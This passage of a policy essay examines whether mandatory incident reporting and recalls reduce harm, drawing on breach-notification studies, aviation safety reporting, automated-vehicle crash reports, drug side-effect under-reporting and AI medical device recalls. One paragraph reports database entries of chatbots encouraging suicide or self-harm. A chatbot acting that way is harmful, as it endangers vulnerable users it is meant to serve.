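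A report that reached every airline could have *warned others* in time. It could also have led officials to *fix the cause*, which was that pilots and controllers understood the same words differently. A duty to report can *deter carelessness*, because a company that must reveal its failures has more reason to prevent them. Many reports together can *inform rules* by showing which failures are common.

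An incident report works as a warning only if it reaches people who can act on it. Repairs need technical detail, deterrence needs publicity or punishment, and rule-makers need figures they can compare. The EU and the American states require AI developers to report incidents to officials, who generally keep the reports confidential. This arrangement suits repairs and new rules better than warnings.

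### Data breach laws and identity theft

The best-studied reporting laws cover lost or stolen personal data. By the end of 2009, 45 US states required companies to tell the people affected. The states adopted these laws at different times, so researchers can compare states that had a law with those that did not yet have one.

Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, estimated that US state disclosure laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1%. They used victims' complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, from 2002 to 2009. They compared the change in complaints after a state adopted a law with the change elsewhere, and allowed for differences in income, unemployment, population and other kinds of fraud.

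The estimate is not very firm. In a draft of the study, Romanosky and colleagues put the effect at 5.7%, with a plausible range of 1.7% to 9.8%. An earlier version, with data up to 2007, had found a fall of only 2%, according to Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws*. That result was not statistically significant, and some of the press concluded that the laws did not work. One objection, on Adam Shostack's blog, was that the data might have been too poor to reveal an effect. The later figures support that objection, but they still rest on victims' complaints, which did not separate thefts by cause. In one survey, 56% of victims did not know how the thief had obtained their data.

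Many people did little after being notified of a data breach. Romanosky and colleagues cite a survey in which 44% of identity theft victims had ignored breach notices. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10% of 163,000 consumers took up free credit monitoring.

Studies disagree on whether breach notification laws reduce data breaches. Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no fall in the number or size of breaches after states passed these laws, and no later fall in the misuse of data. Kim, Wang and Wu (2024), in *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification*, found that companies subject to the laws had significantly fewer breaches. These companies were also more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and to repair weaknesses in their IT controls.

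Breach counts are a poor measure of the laws' effect, because the laws make companies disclose breaches they would otherwise have kept quiet. Fuller reporting could therefore hide a real fall in breaches, which may explain part of Vaaler and Greenwood's result. But publicity alone may not deter a large company much. The retailer TJX reported costs of $178 million from a breach that involved 47 million customer records, yet a year later its quarterly profit had risen by 47%.

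The effect of a breach notification law seems to depend on its details. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) extended the data to 2020 and examined individual provisions. It compared each state that adopted a provision with a "synthetic" state, a mix of states without the provision, weighted so that the mix's earlier identity theft rates closely matched the adopting state's.

| Provision | Estimated change in identity theft reports |
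|---|---|
| Companies must notify a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Companies must notify consumers by a fixed deadline | −9.3% |
| Companies must notify credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Basic duty to notify consumers | −5.6% |
| Consumers can sue | −3.4% |
| No exemption for breaches that the company considers low-risk | +4.9% |

The finding on regulators is the closest to what AI laws require. It suggests that a report can do more good when it reaches someone with the expertise and authority to use it. But companies in those states also had to tell consumers, so Kesari's study does not show that a confidential report alone would help.

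An earlier study by Sullivan and Maniff also found that notifying regulators helped, but it linked fixed deadlines to more identity theft. Kesari attributes the disagreement between the studies to different years and statistical methods. This research offers lawmakers some support for involving a regulator, but little for any particular deadline.

### Confidential reports in aviation

The crash near Dulles helped lead to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in its present form in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report mistakes and hazards to NASA instead of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses and punishes pilots. NASA removes identifying details before adding a report to a public database.

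The system offers limited immunity. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still record the violation, but it will not fine pilots or suspend their licences if they broke the rule unintentionally and reported the event within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents, or pilots the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years.

NASA has received roughly two million reports. When a report reveals a hazard, NASA can alert the FAA, an airport or a manufacturer, and such alerts have led to corrections of misleading charts, confusing runway signs and unclear procedures. Investigators can trace particular corrections to particular reports, which is good evidence that reports help people find and fix hazards.

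Nobody can trace the fall in fatal accidents to the reporting system in the same way. The Dulles crash also prompted the FAA to require equipment that warns crews when they are too close to the ground. Airlines later added collision-avoidance systems and better simulators, and engines became more reliable. The reporting system covered the whole country from the start, so researchers have no comparable group of American pilots without it.

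Denmark offers clearer evidence that legal protection increases reporting. In 2001, it made reporting of aviation incidents mandatory and confidential, and largely exempted those who reported from punishment. Reports from air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The danger had not risen in proportion. Controllers had presumably seen many such events before, but had feared punishment or seen no reason to report them. Because the three changes came together, it is impossible to tell from these figures how much of the increase was due to the protection from punishment.

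### Crash reports from automated vehicles

Since June 2021, NHTSA has required makers and operators of automated vehicles to report certain crashes. Its order covers driverless cars and cars whose software steers and controls speed while a driver supervises. Before then, the agency depended largely on complaints, news reports and what companies chose to disclose.

NHTSA used the reports, along with other evidence, in an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that led to a recall of about two million cars in December 2023. The order also gave officials a way to punish concealment. In October 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, General Motors' self-driving unit, dragged an injured pedestrian about 20 feet along a San Francisco street. Cruise left the dragging out of its report. It later admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay $2 million in federal penalties.

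The raw counts are much less useful than the individual reports. In the first figures for driver-assistance software, published in June 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 of 392 crashes and Honda for 90. These counts don't show how dangerous the two makes were relative to each other, because Tesla's cars automatically send the company data about many crashes, while Honda relied mainly on customers to report them. Drivers of the two makes may also have used the software for very different distances.

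Even Tesla's count was incomplete. NHTSA found in 2024 that the company mainly received data on crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags deploy in only about 18% of police-reported crashes. The order does not require companies to report mileage, so a crash rate cannot be calculated from the reports alone. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, so researchers can calculate a rate for its cars.

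A change in reporting rules can also look like a change in safety. In June 2025, NHTSA stopped requiring reports of some minor crashes, so any later fall in reported crashes could be partly due to the new threshold.

### How much goes unreported

In 2006, Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had checked how many known drug side effects had been reported to official schemes. The median study found that 94% had gone unreported, according to the summary in *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms*, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%. Even for specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was 85%.

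Later studies vary, but some found similarly low reporting rates. The review *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes Canadian research on a life-threatening condition in which the skin dies and peels off. Of 674 cases over six years, only 4% appeared in the national reporting programme. One Australian hospital did much better, with reports for 71.6% of 81 patients who had severe skin reactions to drugs.

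In a Finnish survey, *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland*, 38% of health workers admitted that they had not always reported the reactions they suspected. Health workers fail to report for several reasons, and one is that some don't know how. *Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Ethiopia* (Hailu and Mohammed, 2020) found that this was true of about a third.

A reporting system that misses most cases can still catch a widespread fault. Suppose a drug harms 1,000 people and doctors report 6% of the cases. The regulator receives about 60 reports, which is probably enough to notice a pattern. If the drug harms only ten people, the regulator has about a 46% chance of receiving even one report, or about 80% at the 15% reporting rate for specific serious reactions. Under-reporting therefore does the most damage when events are rare, as the catastrophes covered by the American state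 laws should be. However, there are few frontier model developers and a catastrophe would be hard to overlook, so the reports most likely to go missing are those of the smaller failures that come before one.

AI in medical devices already falls under a mandatory reporting system, and the results are poor. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined reports to the FDA from 2010 to 2023. They linked 943 reports to AI devices, and more than 98% of these concerned fewer than five devices. Without data on use, Babic and colleagues could not tell whether the manufacturers of those devices sold worse products, had more users or reported more diligently.

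The reports also lacked basic facts. None gave the event's location, and 32% had no date. Two reports recorded a death, but both described it as unrelated to the device. The form includes a question about whether the device malfunctioned, which does not suit an AI system that works as designed but performs badly on patients unlike those in its training data.

### Why more recorded incidents need not mean more dangerous AI

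Schwab and colleagues report that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose 55%, from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. The rise could come from more use of AI, more harm per use or fuller recording. The table shows how different combinations of these could produce the same totals. All its figures are invented except the totals in the last column.

| Scenario | Uses of AI | Harmful incidents per 100 million uses | Harmful incidents | Share recorded | Total in database |
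|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100 billion | 1 | 1,000 | 23.3% | 233 |
| 2025, if people used AI more | 200 billion | 0.8 | 1,600 | 22.6% | 362 |
| 2025, if people reported more | 100 billion | 1 | 1,000 | 36.2% | 362 |
| 2025, if AI became more dangerous | 100 billion | 1.554 | 1,554 | 23.3% | 362 |

In the scenario where people use AI more, total harm rises by 60% even though each use is 20% safer. In the scenario where people report more incidents, the number of recorded incidents rises but harm does not. AI becomes more dangerous per use only in the last row. If the database captured only 6% of incidents, the share reported in the typical study of drug side effects, an increase to 9.3% would be enough to produce the whole rise in recorded incidents.

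The database total is also no evidence that AI is safe. If journalists had grown tired of AI stories and covered a smaller share of incidents, harm per use could have risen faster than the total.

Entries can also represent very different amounts of harm. Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for cases in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. They estimated that the 2024 entries described two instances of harm and the 2025 entries described between 10,014 and 110,025. One 2025 entry drew on a statement by OpenAI about numbers of its users, so much of the increase may have come from the company's decision to publish a figure.

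For questions like this, Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating use and harm separately, and giving no answer when the evidence is too weak. If use is growing while harm per use falls, they call the problem "mitigating" and recommend continued monitoring. If use and harm per use are both growing, they call it "escalating" and in need of urgent attention. A regulator that looked only at total harm could not distinguish the two cases.

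California's annual summaries, due from 2027, will not solve this problem on their own, because developers do not have to say in their incident reports how much people use a model. Providers know how many requests their models handle, so regulators could ask for that figure with each report without adding much work.

### Do car recalls prevent accidents?

A recall should reduce harm more directly than a report, because somebody has to repair the product. *Do vehicle recalls reduce the number of accidents?* (Bae and Benítez-Silva, 2011) combined American data on recalls with data on individual drivers' accidents, and estimated that a 10% increase in a model's recall rate reduced its accidents by 0.78% to 1.6%.

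The effect was larger for recalls for hazardous defects, and larger for accidents that injured people than for those that only damaged property. This pattern is consistent with the repairs themselves preventing accidents, although some drivers may also have become more careful after receiving a recall notice. Regulators do not choose vehicle models for recall at random, so other differences between the models could account for part of the result.

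Vehicle models with higher recall repair rates had fewer accidents in the following years. Regulators can influence those rates. *Regulating Product Recall Compliance in the Digital Age* (American Marketing Association, 2021) describes a regulator's online campaign to persuade owners to respond to recalls. In its first year, the campaign led to about 20,700 additional repairs per recall, excluding airbag recalls, where the effect was greater.

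When an AI model runs on the provider's own servers, the provider can replace it without users having to act, so a recall should reduce harm sooner than it does with cars, if the replacement works. The car studies give less reason to expect recalls to reduce harm from models on users' own devices.

### Recalls of medical AI

Two studies count recalls of AI-enabled medical devices, but neither tests whether the recalls protected patients. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, *JAMA Health Forum*, 2025) covers 950 FDA-cleared devices. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), some more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the recalls.

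About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all devices that the FDA clears by the same route. That figure is exaggerated because many of the devices were too new to have had later recalls. But when the researchers accounted for the devices' different ages, the risk of recall was still 3.4% in the first year and about 1.5% a year over the next two, so the early danger seems real. Regulators could reasonably watch AI products most closely just after release.

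At the end of the study, the FDA had not yet closed 108 of the 182 recalls, including 20 that had been open for more than three years. An open recall does not necessarily mean that patients are still at risk, since the only remaining work may be paperwork.

Lee and colleagues also found that devices with no reported clinical testing had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and colleagues, 2026), is less conclusive. It found 43 recalled devices out of 903 and estimated that missing information about clinical studies raised the risk of recall by 39%, but the plausible range ran from a 16% lower risk to a risk 3.5 times as high.

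Recall counts have the same weakness as incident counts. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in the study by Lee and colleagues but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The researchers suggest that investors may have pressed these companies to launch too early, but the companies may also have had more users or looked harder for faults. The study left out software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls, so a company that repaired its products quietly would look safer than one that announced every repair. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's figures.

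### Can reporting do harm?

A duty to report can encourage a company to hide what it knows. In 2016, hackers stole data on 57 million Uber users and drivers. Uber paid them $100,000, presented the payment as a reward for finding a security flaw, and kept the breach secret for a year, although state laws required it to notify the people affected. In 2022, a jury convicted Uber's former security chief of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime. Staff may also avoid writing down concerns or looking for faults they would have to report.

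Denmark's experience suggests that protection from punishment can lead people to report more incidents. It worked for individual air traffic controllers, who feared for their jobs and licences. An AI company that reports an incident could also face lawsuits and lose customers, even if the regulator promises not to fine it. The cases of Uber and Cruise suggest that it would also help to treat honest mistakes leniently but punish companies for concealing them. This works only if officials can discover concealed mistakes in some other way, such as through whistleblowers or access to a company's logs.

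Too many reports can also make people miss the important ones. This could explain why Kesari found that identity theft rose when states refused to exempt low-risk breaches, since people who receive constant warnings may stop reading them. Consumers may also have become more aware of identity theft and complained more often, though Kesari found little evidence for this. Exempting low-risk breaches reduces the number of warnings, but it lets a company judge how serious its own failures are. For AI, a regulator could let developers log minor events instead of reporting each one, and the regulator could then inspect a random sample of the entries.

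Reports with too little detail may be worse than none if people think they are complete. *Why are there deadly drugs?* warns that such reports give doctors and patients a false sense of security. California's first annual summary could have this effect. State officials judged that even the attack on Hugging Face fell below the law's threshold, so a summary that recorded no critical safety incidents in 2026 could be accurate and still badly mislead readers. The state could reduce that risk by listing, next to the total, the kinds of events that developers do not have to report.
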